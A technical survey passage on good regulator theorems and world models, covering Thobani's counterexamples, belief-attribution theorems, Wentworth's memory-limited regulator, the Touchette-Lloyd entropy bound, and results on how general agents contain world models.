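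Without the assumption about the outside state, Baltieri and colleagues can still prove that the controller models the whole on-target system, including the plant and the controller itself. Here a model is a simplified copy in which every state of the full system corresponds to a controller state, though many system states may share one. When the system moves to its next state, the controller moves to the corresponding state. Even a controller that never changes state qualifies, but they call its model trivial. They also stress that the correspondence exists in an outside designer's description of the systems and need not be a mechanism within the controller. They show that such a model lets an observer interpret the controller as having beliefs. Virgo and colleagues note that the result is also limited to controllers that can observe the plant completely.

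### Thobani's bicycle spring

Thobani argues that even Wonham's one-to-one map is too weak to count as an internal model. The main example is a bicycle with suspension on bumpy ground. The outside system is the ground under the front wheel, and its state is the ground's height and the coming change in that height. The plant is the frame, and the controller is the suspension spring. Regulation is perfect whenever the frame is level, which happens exactly when the ground is level.

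Thobani stipulates that each change in height is half the one before, and that the ground is flat after a change smaller than 0.1. Starting from a height of 10 with a first change of 0.4, the ground rises to 10.4, 10.6, 10.7 and 10.75, then stays there. The force on the spring is different at each height, so the spring's length is too. Because the ground follows a fixed rule, the spring's length also follows one, and the two change together. Thobani also checks the four assumptions and concludes that they all hold. In particular, the error signal is the change in force on the spring, which is zero on level ground.

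Yet the spring doesn't seem to model the ground. It doesn't use the correspondence, which is just a by-product of the ground pushing on it. It also can't be run "offline" to predict what the ground will do next, because all its information about the ground comes from the ground moment by moment.

The example has two problems. On level ground a real suspension spring carries the same weight at any altitude, so its length would be the same on every plateau and detectability would fail. Clamping the spring between a moving floor and a rigid beam would fix this. The more serious problem is that the spring doesn't regulate anything, since the frame ends up level only because the ground does. But the theorem never requires the controller to contribute to regulation. Wonham compares the outside system to an orchestra, with the plant and controller as its "attentive but passive audience".

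It is also doubtful that the spring satisfies error feedback. In Wonham's verbal description, outside forces drive the controller only when the system is off target, but the ground pushes on the spring all the time. The formal condition requires only that the controller's present state determine its next state, across every joint state on target. This fails if those joint states include two in which the ground is level at different heights but the spring has the same length, because the spring will then move to a different length in each case. Thobani's spring meets the condition because its length always matches the ground, which excludes such cases.

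A simple physical test separates the spring from the integrator. The integrator's output stays at $-2$ when it is disconnected from its error signal, whereas the spring returns to its natural length when the ground is removed. So the spring is a fair counterexample to the claim that a one-to-one map with matching steps is enough for a model, but a weak counterexample to the theorem as Wonham intended it.

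### The rock on the beach

Thobani anticipates the reply that the principle should require the controller to be causally cut off from the outside system while regulation is perfect. He responds that people who cite the principle in claims about brains rarely check such conditions. He also gives a second example, in which the controller is a radioactive rock and the outside system is waves that alternate between high and low. A high first wave throws the rock far up the beach, and a low one drags it to the seabed. No later wave moves the rock, but its decay acts as a clock.

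The rock's position records the first wave and its radioactivity records how much time has passed, so together they determine the current wave. We can therefore group the rock's states by whether they occur with high or low waves, and the rock will alternate between the two groups as the waves change. Thobani's construction works for any controller with a clock and a record of the outside system's initial state, provided the outside system follows a fixed rule.

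Thobani adds that a person couldn't generally use the rock to predict the waves, because reading it would require an infinite list of clock states. That seems wrong for this example. The 2025 LessWrong post *Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle* notes in its retelling that it is enough to know whether an even or odd number of hours has passed. Someone with a Geiger counter and a view of the beach could forecast the next wave. The objection that the rock itself does nothing with the information still stands.

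The same post gives a simpler example of two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton. Each is a model of the other by the principle's standard, but if someone smashes one, the other keeps running as before. An integrator differs from these clocks because a change in the disturbance creates an error, which changes the integrator's state. The theorem doesn't capture this difference because it describes the controller only while the error is zero.

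### A stricter definition of a model

Thobani proposes that a genuine model must make predictions that represent variables in the target system, and that an agent must be able to use these predictions to guide its behaviour. Thobani is less sure that a model must also be able to run without outside input, and thinks requiring complete independence from such input would be too strict.

The spring and the rock fail this stricter test. The oscillator in the tank example arguably passes, because its state predicts the disturbance and the controller uses that state to cancel it. So the classical examples may contain genuine models of disturbances even though Wonham's criteria don't guarantee one. But no one has shown that good regulation requires a model in Thobani's sense, and Thobani leaves this for future work.

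*Seven ways* asks whether the principle could serve as a selection theorem for systems with world models. It accepts the proof, and prefers this notion of a model to the 1970 one because this one captures how the environment changes. But it concludes that the principle's conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for agent-like behaviour. An agent that steers the world from bad states to good ones needs information about the bad ones, and the theorem covers only the good ones. Randomness is also an obstacle, because if each new disturbance depended on a coin toss, no controller running on its own could match it, and a good one would have to keep responding to its sensors.

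## Interpreting any successful regulator as having beliefs

The internal model principle doesn't cover an ordinary thermostat. In 2025, Virgo and colleagues proved a theorem that does, and it also covers regulators that observe only part of their environment. To do this, they changed the definition of a model. Instead of looking for a mapping from the system's states to the regulator's actions, as Conant and Ashby did, they ask whether an outside observer can consistently describe the regulator as holding beliefs about its environment.

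### Two coupled machines

The theorem treats the agent and its environment as two deterministic machines that exchange signals in discrete time steps. The agent has a set of internal states $X$. A function $r: X \to A$ gives its action in each state, and a function $u: X \times S \to X$ gives its next state from its current state and the latest sensor reading. The environment has a set of states $Y$ and a function $e: Y \times A \to Y \times S$ that maps its current state and the agent's action to its next state and a sensor reading. In each step, the agent acts, the environment changes and produces a reading, and the agent updates its state.

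An observer then picks a good set $G$ of pairs $(x, y)$ of agent and environment states. For a thermostat, $G$ might contain all the pairs in which the room is at an acceptable temperature. For an animal that regulates its own body, it might contain all the pairs in which its body temperature is safe, whatever state the environment is in. The agent is a good regulator if there is a regulating set $R$, a non-empty subset of $G$ that the coupled system never leaves once inside.

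This standard is lenient. Things have to go well forever from only one starting point, whereas the internal model principle requires the system to reach its target from every starting point. The agent also doesn't have to contribute to the result. An agent that does nothing is a good regulator of a pencil balanced exactly on its tip, because the pencil stays up if nothing disturbs it. *The Algorithmic Regulator* is stricter about this and counts a regulator as good only if the outcome is more compressible with the regulator than with the regulator's output set to zero.

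### Belief maps and the theorem

A belief map $\psi$ assigns to each agent state $x$ the set $\psi(x)$ of environment states that the observer takes the agent to consider possible. If the set has one member, the agent is certain. If it is the whole of $Y$, the agent considers every environment state possible. An empty set means the attributed beliefs contradict each other.

The observer can't assign these sets at will, because they have to change as a sensible person's beliefs would. Suppose someone knows that the environment is in some set of states $B$, takes action $a$ and receives reading $s$. The new state must then lie in

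$$\text{update}(B, a, s) = \{\, y' : (y', s) = e(y, a) \text{ for some } y \in B \,\}$$

In other words, the person works out what could follow from each state in $B$ and discards whatever doesn't fit the reading. Virgo and colleagues also let the person forget some of this, so the new belief may include extra possibilities, but it may not leave out any that the update allows. The belief map is consistent if, for every state $x$ and reading $s$,

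$$\text{update}(\psi(x), r(x), s) \subseteq \psi(u(x, s))$$

This is like Bayesian updating without the probabilities. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) had earlier defined a probabilistic version, in which each physical state of a system corresponds to a probability distribution.

The observer also needs a normative map $\phi$, where $\phi(x)$ is the set of environment states that satisfy the agent's goal when the agent is in state $x$. According to the theorem, an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that update consistently, are free of contradiction in at least one state, and always imply that its goal is satisfied, meaning $\psi(x) \subseteq \phi(x)$ for every $x$.

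The proof is short because, as Virgo and colleagues put it, $\psi$ and $\phi$ are $R$ and $G$ "in disguise". They define $\psi(x)$ as the set of all $y$ for which $(x, y)$ is in $R$, and define $\phi(x)$ in the same way from $G$. The system never leaves $R$ if and only if $\psi$ is consistent, since both conditions require the next environment state to be among those that $R$ pairs with the agent's next state. $R$ is non-empty if and only if some $\psi(x)$ is non-empty, and $R$ lies inside $G$ if and only if every $\psi(x)$ lies inside $\phi(x)$.

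### A thermostat with two states

Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when its heater is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. A sensor reads "cold" at 19 °C or below, "fine" at 20 °C and "warm" at 21 °C or above. The thermostat has two states, on and off. A cold reading switches it on, a warm reading switches it off, and a fine reading leaves it unchanged. The observer chooses 19 to 21 °C as the good range.

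Starting from on at 19 °C, the system goes to on at 20, off at 21, off at 20, and back to on at 19. These four pairs are the only regulating set, and they give the following maps:

| Thermostat's state | Belief, $\psi$ | Goal, $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|
| On | 19 or 20 °C | 19, 20 or 21 °C |
| Off | 20 or 21 °C | 19, 20 or 21 °C |

As an example of one update, suppose the thermostat is on and the belief attributed to that state is that the room is at 19 or 20 °C. The heater runs, so the room must now be at 20 or 21 °C. If the reading is "fine", only 20 °C is possible. The thermostat stays on, and the belief for the on state includes 20 °C, so the condition holds. A person would now know the exact temperature, but a thermostat with two states can't retain that, so the definition has to allow forgetting. If the reading is "warm", only 21 °C is possible. The thermostat switches off, and the belief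 for the off state includes 21 °C, so the condition holds again. The belief rules out a "cold" reading, so the updated set of possible temperatures is empty and the condition holds automatically.

The two belief sets overlap at 20 °C, and the readings determine which one applies. By contrast, the belief sets that Baltieri and colleagues attribute to controllers under the internal model principle never overlap, and observations do not affect them.

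The beliefs also depend on the observer's choices. If the observer widens the good range to 18–22 °C, the same four pairs still form a regulating set, but so does a larger set that pairs the on state with 18 to 21 °C and the off state with 19 to 22 °C. The observer may now describe the thermostat as less certain about the temperature, even though neither the thermostat nor the room has changed.

The thermostat doesn't have to contain any information about heaters for this interpretation to work. The consistency condition for the original four pairs depends only on what the heater does at 19 and 20 °C and what happens without it at 20 and 21 °C. An observer could attribute to the thermostat a model in which heating a room at 25 °C makes it colder, and the beliefs would still be consistent. The beliefs don't have to be true either. If someone swaps the heater for an air conditioner while the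 thermostat is on, the room will keep getting colder, but the observer can still say that the thermostat believes the room is at 19 or 20 °C, because consistency depends on the attributed model, not the real room. So the theorem doesn't show that the thermostat has a world model, since the observer supplies the information about what actions do.

### The doorstop and the detective

Conant and Ashby thought their theorem made it pointless to design a regulator without first building a model. Virgo and colleagues reject that conclusion for their own theorem, and use a doorstop to explain why. A doorstop has one state and holds the door open just by being there. Its belief set is the whole of $R$, which may be very complicated if the door and its surroundings are. But the belief never changes, so the observer can say only that the doorstop believes that things are in $R$ and that, if they are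 in $R$ now, they still will be in a moment. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and doubt that it is worth taking seriously. The same interpretation applies to the insulated cover in the greenhouse and the putter fixed at 63 degrees, which were problems for the 1970 theorem, because each has only one state and so an unchanging belief.

Their opposite case is a detective who looks for clues and questions witnesses until only one suspect is left. If the detective learns that the butler has an alibi, the detective's state changes to one whose set of possible culprits excludes the butler. The detective decides what to do next based on who is left, and that choice affects what they find out. Virgo and colleagues say that the detective is "intertwined" with the environment, and they expect the beliefs attributed in such a case to reflect real knowledge.

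Artificial life researchers, who build simulated creatures and simple robots, have produced many systems that succeed at a task with no apparent model. The best known are Valentino Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles of 1984. In the simplest ones with two light sensors, each sensor drives one wheel. If each sensor is wired to the wheel on its own side, the wheel nearer the light turns faster and the vehicle steers away. If the wires cross, it steers towards the light. Smart (2020), in *Planet Braitenberg*, attributes such behaviour to simple internal control combined with well-placed sensors. If an observer decides that the vehicle with uncrossed wires has the goal of avoiding a lamp, and it succeeds, the theorem applies. The vehicle needs only enough internal state to pass its latest readings to its motors, so the attributed belief is something like "the lamp is on the left", which lasts until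 the next reading.

Randall Beer's simulated agent, which uses a small evolved neural network to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds, is a harder case. Clark, commenting on this work in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, writes that such behaviours seem, on the surface, good candidates for a more traditional explanation. The doorstop's kind of belief can't explain this behaviour, because if the agent starts from the same place and moves differently for circles and diamonds, its internal state must differ between them at some point. But it needn't have a circle detector, and it needn't remember the shape for long, because its position can serve as the record. (The theorem allows the observer to count the agent's position as part of the environment.) Virgo and colleagues place many artificial-life systems somewhere between the doorstop and the detective.

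This reconciles "every good regulator has a model" with the apparent counterexamples, but only because the claim no longer rules out any mechanism. The theorem doesn't show which tasks a mechanism as simple as a doorstop can do and which require drawing inferences from evidence. Virgo and colleagues leave triviality and intertwinedness as informal ideas that need more work.

### The goal as an assumption

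The theorem isn't evidence that successful regulators have goals. Its conclusion mentions a goal, but the observer chose $G$ at the start, and $\phi$ only restates that choice one agent state at a time. Unlike the belief map, the normative map doesn't have to pass a consistency test.

The four pairs in the thermostat's cycle also lie inside the good sets "the room stays below 30 °C" and, if the observer adds the previous temperature to the environment's state, "the room never stays at one temperature for two minutes in a row". The thermostat is therefore a good regulator for both. An observer can even let $G$ contain every pair, which makes every agent a good regulator in every environment, with complete uncertainty as one of its permissible beliefs.

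Virgo and colleagues say that the good set $G$ is not a physical property of the system. If the agent is a robot, $G$ might be part of its designer's specification. If it is an organism, a biologist might use $G$ to stand for a hypothesis about its evolutionary history. We could likewise let $G$ be whatever the selection process rewarded, for any product of selection. That would put the selector's criterion into our description of the agent, but the theorem would give no reason to think that the agent represents it.

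McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, reach a more general result. They let the observer choose both an imagined environment and a goal, and show that a behaviour is the single best way to reach some goal in some environment if and only if it is deterministic. For any deterministic behaviour, the observer can imagine an environment in which the first departure from it destroys every chance of success. They call the result, in a sense, a "no-go theorem", because being optimal for some goal does not mark out a special class of systems whose behaviour would reveal them as agents.

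They also show that attributed beliefs and goals are hard to separate. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an agent has already succeeded, in which case action $A$ would bring a second success, and a 10% chance that it hasn't, in which case it needs action $B$ to succeed. If only the first success matters, the best choice is $B$, just as it would be if the agent were sure that it had not yet succeeded. An observer who doesn't know the goal could easily get the agent's belief wrong.

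### The debt to Dennett

The idea that beliefs and goals belong to a way of describing a system comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. We can work from its physical makeup, from what it was designed to do, or from the intentional stance, which means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense.

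Dennett gives an example similar to the doorstop, a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. These attributions correctly predict that the lectern will stay put, but Dennett dismisses them because everyone already knew it would, so they add no predictive power. Anyone can adopt the intentional stance, but how well it predicts is an objective matter. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Bennett suggests a further test, that talk of beliefs and goals should unify behaviour that the underlying mechanism does not unify. An animal that looks for food in many ways, prompted by different senses, may pass this test, while a thermostat presumably fails because one mechanism accounts for all its switching.

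Virgo and colleagues accept that the stance is optional and that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. But they replace Dennett's test of prediction with a test of consistency. Biehl and Virgo had already done this in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), which extended the approach to agents that act on the beliefs attributed to them. Consistency is exact, so two observers who agree on the machines and the maps can't disagree about whether it holds. Its disadvantage is that it admits the doorstop, which Dennett's vaguer test excludes.

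Dennett also argues that the choice of interpretation matters less for complicated systems. A thermostat's control mechanism could equally well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states aren't about temperature in any rich sense. If it also had an eye that could spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying its own fuel, fewer other settings would suit it. With enough such additions, practically only one interpretation is left, though others always remain possible in principle. This is probably the best available argument that the observer's freedom to choose an interpretation is harmless for systems like the detective. But it applies to richly connected systems, and success at regulation doesn't by itself make a system richly connected.

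Virgo and colleagues say that the observer has to choose where to draw the agent's boundary, what to treat as its goal, and how to interpret it as achieving that goal. They suggest several ways to reduce the observer's role. One is to study every possible boundary, goal and regulating set together, without privileging any of them. Another is to score the choices numerically and prefer the better ones, as measures of goal-directedness are meant to do for goals. A third, taken from theories of life that emphasise metabolism, is to let the good set consist of all the states in which the system still exists. That would give an organism a goal that doesn't depend on the observer, although a rock would also satisfy it.

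## When limited memory forces an agent to keep a model

Wentworth's repaired version of the good regulator theorem, the main result of *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, is about an agent that must store information before it learns which task the information is for. If its memory is limited and many different tasks might come up, whatever the agent keeps must be equivalent to a probability distribution over the states of the system it acts on. The theorem doesn't apply to a doorstop, which has no memory, even though an observer can attribute beliefs to it.

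### Wentworth's repaired theorem

The agent receives data $X$, which carries information about the system's state $S$, and keeps only a summary $M$ of it. Then it receives $Y$, which determines the task, and chooses an action $R$ using only $M$ and $Y$. The outcome depends on $R$, $S$ and $Y$, and the agent maximises expected utility.

The posterior $P(S \mid X)$ is the distribution over states that Bayes' rule gives after seeing $X$. According to the theorem, the smallest $M$ that still allows optimal play is equivalent to the posterior, meaning that two sets of data lead to the same $M$ if and only if they lead to the same posterior.

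To prove this, Wentworth assumes for simplicity that only one strategy is optimal, where a strategy gives an action for every possible $X$ and $Y$. Suppose two sets of data, $x$ and $x'$, give the same posterior. The agent then faces the same decision problem after either of them, whatever $Y$ is. The same actions are therefore optimal, and an $M$ that distinguished $x$ from $x'$ would contain more information than the agent needs. Now suppose the posteriors differ. Wentworth assumes that the set of tasks is rich enough that the optimal actions differ for at least one value of $Y$. For that $Y$, the agent can choose the right action in both cases only if $M$ differs too.

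### A coin and some later bets

Suppose $S$ is the bias of a coin, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. The agent sees four flips. Later, someone offers it a ticket that pays £1 if the next flip is heads, at a price of 25p, 40p, 60p or 75p.

| Heads in four flips | Chance of heads on the next flip | Tickets worth buying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/6 | None |
| 1 | 2/6 | 25p |
| 2 | 3/6 | 25p, 40p |
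| 3 | 4/6 | 25p, 40p, 60p |
| 4 | 5/6 | All four |

There are 16 possible sequences of flips, but the posterior depends only on the number of heads. Each of the five rows calls for different purchases, so the agent has to remember which row it is in. The rows are equally likely, so remembering the row takes $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32, bits.

If the agent knows that the price will always be 40p, it only needs to remember whether it saw at least two heads, which takes 0.97 bits. If the price will always be 5p, it should buy every time and can forget the flips.

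It's harder to make the set of tasks rich enough than the table suggests. Suppose the agent sometimes sees ten flips instead of four. Five heads in ten and two heads in four both make the next flip an even chance, so the agent should make the same choice about any ticket on that flip in both cases. But the posteriors differ, because ten flips are stronger evidence that the coin is close to fair. The agent has to distinguish the two cases only if it might be offered a different kind of ticket, such as one that costs 28p and pays £1 if the next two flips are both heads. The chance of two heads is 0.286 after two heads in four and 0.269 after five in ten, so that ticket is worth buying only in the first case.

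$M$ is equivalent to the posterior only in the sense that each posterior has its own value of $M$. In the four-flip case, the agent could store one of five arbitrary symbols and use a table to look up which tickets to buy. $M$ also contains nothing about the effects of actions, since placing a bet doesn't change the coin. So the theorem shows that the agent keeps information about the state of its environment, which is less than a world model.

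### Which conditions a trained network meets

Wentworth lists four conditions under which a regulator should use a model internally:

1. The regulator makes optimal decisions.
2. Information arrives in more than one part, and the regulator has to keep the earlier part until it decides.
3. Keeping information is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as optimal play allows.
4. Later information can select among many tasks, so that for any two different posteriors there is some task in which the best action differs.

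One reader commented under the post that, at least under plausible conditions, the theorem can be used to prove the important conclusion that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks "will build, remember, and use internal models of their environments". That conclusion depends on how many of the four conditions such networks meet.

The second condition is the easiest to meet. A deployed network no longer has its training data, only the weights that training produced, so we can treat the data as $X$ and the weights as $M$. The condition less clearly holds within a single conversation. A transformer, the design behind most language models, can access all the earlier text in its context window, so it doesn't have to compress it into a summary.

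Trained networks don't play optimally, and the theorem has no version for near-optimal agents. In the coin example, suppose all four prices are equally likely. An agent that remembers the number of heads makes an average profit of 12.58p per offer. An agent that remembers only whether there were at least two heads makes 11.25p, so its regret is about 11%. A selection process that tolerates this much regret could produce either agent.

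The condition on memory is probably the furthest from how people train networks, because ordinary training scores a network's outputs, not how much information it retains. Without this condition, $M$ must still be enough to determine the posterior, but it could be a complete recording of the flips, which nobody would call a model of the coin. So the rich set of tasks forces the agent to keep the information that determines the posterior, but only the pressure to save memory makes it discard the rest.

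A network much smaller than its training data can't store all of it, but that limit doesn't push the network to store as little as possible. A network with more capacity than it needs can still keep irrelevant details. The theorem also requires optimal play, so it doesn't apply to a network too small to play optimally.

Language models may come closest to meeting the condition on tasks, since almost any question can follow almost any text, but no training set is likely to separate every pair of posteriors over something as complicated as the world. The proof compares only two posteriors at a time, so a weaker conclusion holds even if the condition is not fully met. An optimal agent must distinguish any two posteriors that some task separates. For a trained network, the relevant tasks are those that affected its score in training.

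### The Touchette-Lloyd bound

A later LessWrong post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, addresses the entropy case, which Wentworth had left open. When a reader asked for a practical example, its author replied that it was a toy model.

An older result about entropy requires neither optimal play nor minimal memory. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd (2000) proved that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit more than is possible without that information.

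The exact statement is in a longer paper, Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. A system starts in state $X$, the controller takes action $C$, and the system ends in state $X'$. An open-loop controller chooses $C$ without any information about $X$. A closed-loop controller lets $C$ depend on $X$, and the mutual information $I(X;C)$ measures how strongly. It is the number of bits by which seeing the action reduces one's uncertainty about the starting state. The bound is

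$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C)$$

where $\Delta H_{\text{closed}} = H(X) - H(X')$ is the fall in entropy that the closed-loop controller achieves, and $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ is the largest fall that any open-loop controller can achieve from any starting distribution.

Suppose the system is three switches, each on or off at random, so $H(X)$ is 3 bits. The controller can flip any combination of them. If it can't see the switches, they stay just as random whichever ones it flips, so $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} = 0$. If it sees the first two and turns off whichever are on, only the third remains random. The entropy falls by 2 bits, and $I(X;C)$ is also 2 bits, so the controller reaches the bound exactly. Touchette and Lloyd also work through a single switch with a noisy sensor. If the switch is equally likely to start on or off and the sensor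 is wrong one time in ten, the mutual information and the fall in entropy are both 0.53 bits.

The proof looks at one action at a time. Whenever a closed-loop controller takes action $c$, it does exactly what an open-loop controller that always takes $c$ would do, but it starts from the narrower distribution of states in which it chooses $c$. The entropy therefore falls by at most $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ from that distribution. Averaging over the actions gives

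$$H(X' \mid C) \ge H(X \mid C) - \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$$

The final entropy $H(X')$ is at least $H(X' \mid C)$, and $H(X) - H(X \mid C)$ is the mutual information, which gives the bound.

The proof applies the open-loop maximum to these narrower distributions, so the maximum has to cover every starting distribution. *Proof Explained*, the second part of an exposition that began on LessWrong in December 2025, uses a hostile environment to show what goes wrong otherwise. The state is a string of five bits. If the controller guesses the string correctly, it becomes all zeros. Otherwise, it becomes a random string other than all zeros. Suppose two strings are equally likely at the start. A controller that sees which one it is removes 1 bit of entropy using 1 bit of information. The best open-loop controller guesses one of the two and raises the entropy from 1 bit to about 3.48. If we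 used that result as the baseline, the bound would limit the sighted controller's entropy reduction to $-2.48 + 1 = -1.48$ bits, even though it removes 1 bit.

### Inferring information from performance

*Proof Explained* presents the bound as a selection theorem. If we observe or select a policy that reduces entropy by more than $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$, the mutual information between its actions and the environment must be at least as large as that excess. We can infer this from the states before and after, without seeing the actions.

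The inferred amount can be far too low. In another of the post's examples, a wrong guess leaves the five-bit string unchanged, and the open-loop maximum is 1 bit. A policy that reads the first four bits and always guesses 1 for the last lowers the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. The theorem implies that this policy uses at least 1.17 bits of information, but it uses 4. If all the starting strings end in 1, the same policy lowers the entropy from 4 bits to 0, and the inferred minimum rises to 3. In the hostile environment, where the open-loop maximum is 0, the same test gives all 4 bits.

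If the row of switches also has a reset button that turns everything off, $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ rises to 3 bits. A controller that reads all three switches and turns off the right ones still uses 3 bits of information, but the bound no longer shows that it uses any, because a controller that blindly presses the button does equally well. The insulated cover caused the same problem for the 1970 theorem. Touchette and Lloyd's bound handles it better, because it then gives a minimum of zero bits, whereas under the 1970 theorem the button-presser would count as a model.

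The theorem covers only one step of control. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the multi-step version "very weak" because it guarantees only that some strategy obeys the bound. The one-bit-for-one-bit exchange also applies only to entropy. Someone with a 50-bit password can send a million-bit message through a locked channel that would otherwise let almost nothing through, so a small amount of information can greatly increase what someone can do.

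Even a very simple controller can have mutual information between state and action. The controller for the switches could be two wires, each running from one switch's sensor to the motor that flips that switch. Its actions reveal the state only in the weak sense that a thermostat's do. A controller can also have this mutual information without benefiting from it. If it flips the second switch whenever the first is on, the entropy stays at 3 bits. *Proof Explained* lists as an open question whether a similar theorem could show that a policy models how the environment changes, not just its current state.

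### The algorithmic regulator

Another open question in the post is whether Kolmogorov complexity can replace entropy. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a typical record of a million coin tosses has no description much shorter than itself. Unlike entropy, which requires a probability distribution, Kolmogorov complexity applies to the record of a single run.

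Giulio Ruffini had already proposed a theorem of this kind in *The Algorithmic Regulator*. Ruffini treats the world $W$ and the regulator $R$ as deterministic programs that exchange signals and produce an output, such as a record of temperature errors. The measure of success is the gap

$$\Delta = K(\text{output with the regulator off}) - K(\text{output with the regulator on})$$

In Ruffini's sense, the regulator has a model of the world if its program and the world's program share information. The amount they share is $M(W{:}R) = K(W) + K(R) - K(W,R)$, the number of bits saved by describing them together instead of separately. (This $M$ is unrelated to Wentworth's summary.) Unlike the mutual information in Touchette and Lloyd's bound, this shared information can be about the laws of the world as well as its state.

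An observer who sees the output $x$ then asks which pair of programs produced it, starting from a prior that favours short programs, with each extra bit of length halving a program's probability. Ruffini's main inequality is

$$P\big((W,R) \mid x\big) \le C \, 2^{M(W:R)} \, 2^{-\Delta}$$

where $C$ is a constant and the observer also takes the complexity of the regulator-off output as given. The proof uses the fact that anyone with $W$ can compute that output, so $W$ must be at least about as complex as the output is. If $W$ is complex and the regulated output is simple, the pair is an unnecessarily long explanation of the output unless $W$ and $R$ have a lot in common. With a gap of 900 bits, for example, a pair that shares 880 bits has probability at most $C \times 2^{-20}$, or about $C$ in a million.

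Ruffini goes further and concludes that the total probability of all pairs whose shared information falls at least $k$ bits short of $\Delta$ is at most about $2^{-k}$. This doesn't seem to follow, because the inequality limits each pair separately and there can be enormously many pairs. Suppose a world contains a random string of 1,000 bits, which it prints if the regulator is off, and that it prints 1,000 zeros if the regulator sends a 1. A regulator that always sends 1 produces a gap of about 1,000 bits while sharing almost no information with the world. Each such world has a probability of roughly $2^{-1000}$, as the inequality requires. But there are $2^{1000}$ of them, one for each string, and their combined probability doesn't shrink as the strings get longer. Like the reset button, this example shows that a large gap isn't enough to make shared information likely.

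Ruffini notes that shared information would not imply that the regulator contains a copy of the process it regulates. An on/off thermostat, which the internal model principle excludes, qualifies because its rule reflects a few facts, such as that heating warms the room. Ruffini also describes regulators as having an objective and a planner, but only in an "as-if" sense. The objective is to make the output simple, which is already how the theorem measures success. The planner is just the regulator's policy, and Ruffini acknowledges that its existence is "tautological" for any deterministic regulator.

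### Information without a simulator

All three results concern amounts of information and leave open how the agent organises it. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) state this limit for a similar theorem in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. They consider an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions, where every set of transition probabilities is equally likely at first, and any reward that isn't the same in every state. They prove that learning which deterministic policy is optimal then gives exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment. Relabelling the actions turns any policy into any other, so each of the $m^n$ policies is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments.

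For a robot with ten positions and four moves, that is 20 bits. Harwood and colleagues write that their result "makes no claims about the form or implementation" of an internal world model. Here, a table listing one move for each of the ten positions is enough. Someone who knows the reward can learn something about the floor plan from that table, but the robot can't use it to predict where a move will lead. To do that, it would need the probability of each next position for all 40 combinations of position and move, which takes 360 separate probabilities.

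## Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

The result of Harwood and colleagues implies that an optimal policy for a single reward contains too little information to determine the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that can pursue many goals in the same environment. They prove that if the agent is competent enough, its choices determine every transition probability to within a known error. The choices therefore contain a world model in the sense of information about what actions do, which none of the earlier theorems guarantees.

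The paper appeared at a machine learning conference in 2025 as *General agents need world models*. The current version's title uses "contain" instead of "need", which is closer to what the proof shows.

### The environment, the goals and the agent

The environment consists of states, actions and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, with no built-in reward. The theorem makes four assumptions about it:

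- It has finitely many states, and at least two actions.
- The agent always sees the current state.
- The transition probabilities never change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions.

The last assumption excludes irreversible events. If a robot can fall down the stairs and never get up again, the theorem doesn't apply to its environment.

Goals are built from sub-goals. Each sub-goal specifies desired states or actions and whether they must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal is an ordered list of sub-goals, and its depth $n$ is the length of the list. The agent must meet the sub-goals in order, and if it misses a "next step" sub-goal, it fails the whole goal. Sequential goals can be joined by "or". In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer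 and raise the alarm. To choose well, it has to weigh the chance that the repair goes wrong against the chance of finding an engineer, and the proof relies on comparisons of this kind.

The agent is a deterministic goal-conditioned policy, so the same goal and history always lead to the same action. Its failure rate $\delta$ is its largest regret on any goal of depth $n$ or less, measured as a fraction of the best achievable success probability for that goal.

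According to the theorem, the policy then determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability $P$, with

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.7$ and an optimal agent ($\delta = 0$), the bound is 0.22 at depth 10 and 0.065 at depth 101. If $\delta$ rises to 0.5, the bound at depth 101 is 0.092.

### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has trouble with a rug. When it drives forward from the rug, it reaches the doorway with probability 0.7. Otherwise its wheels slip and it ends up somewhere else. A questioner who doesn't know this number gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

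- Turn left now, then drive forward from the rug ten times, reaching the doorway at most $r$ times.
- Turn right now, then drive forward from the rug ten times, reaching the doorway more than $r$ times.

The first turn commits the robot to one option. The number of successes $X$ follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in ten tosses of a biased coin, which gives these chances:

| $r$ | At most $r$ successes | More than $r$ successes | Best first turn | Turns allowed if $\delta = 0.5$ |
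|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right | Either |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left | Either |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left | Left |

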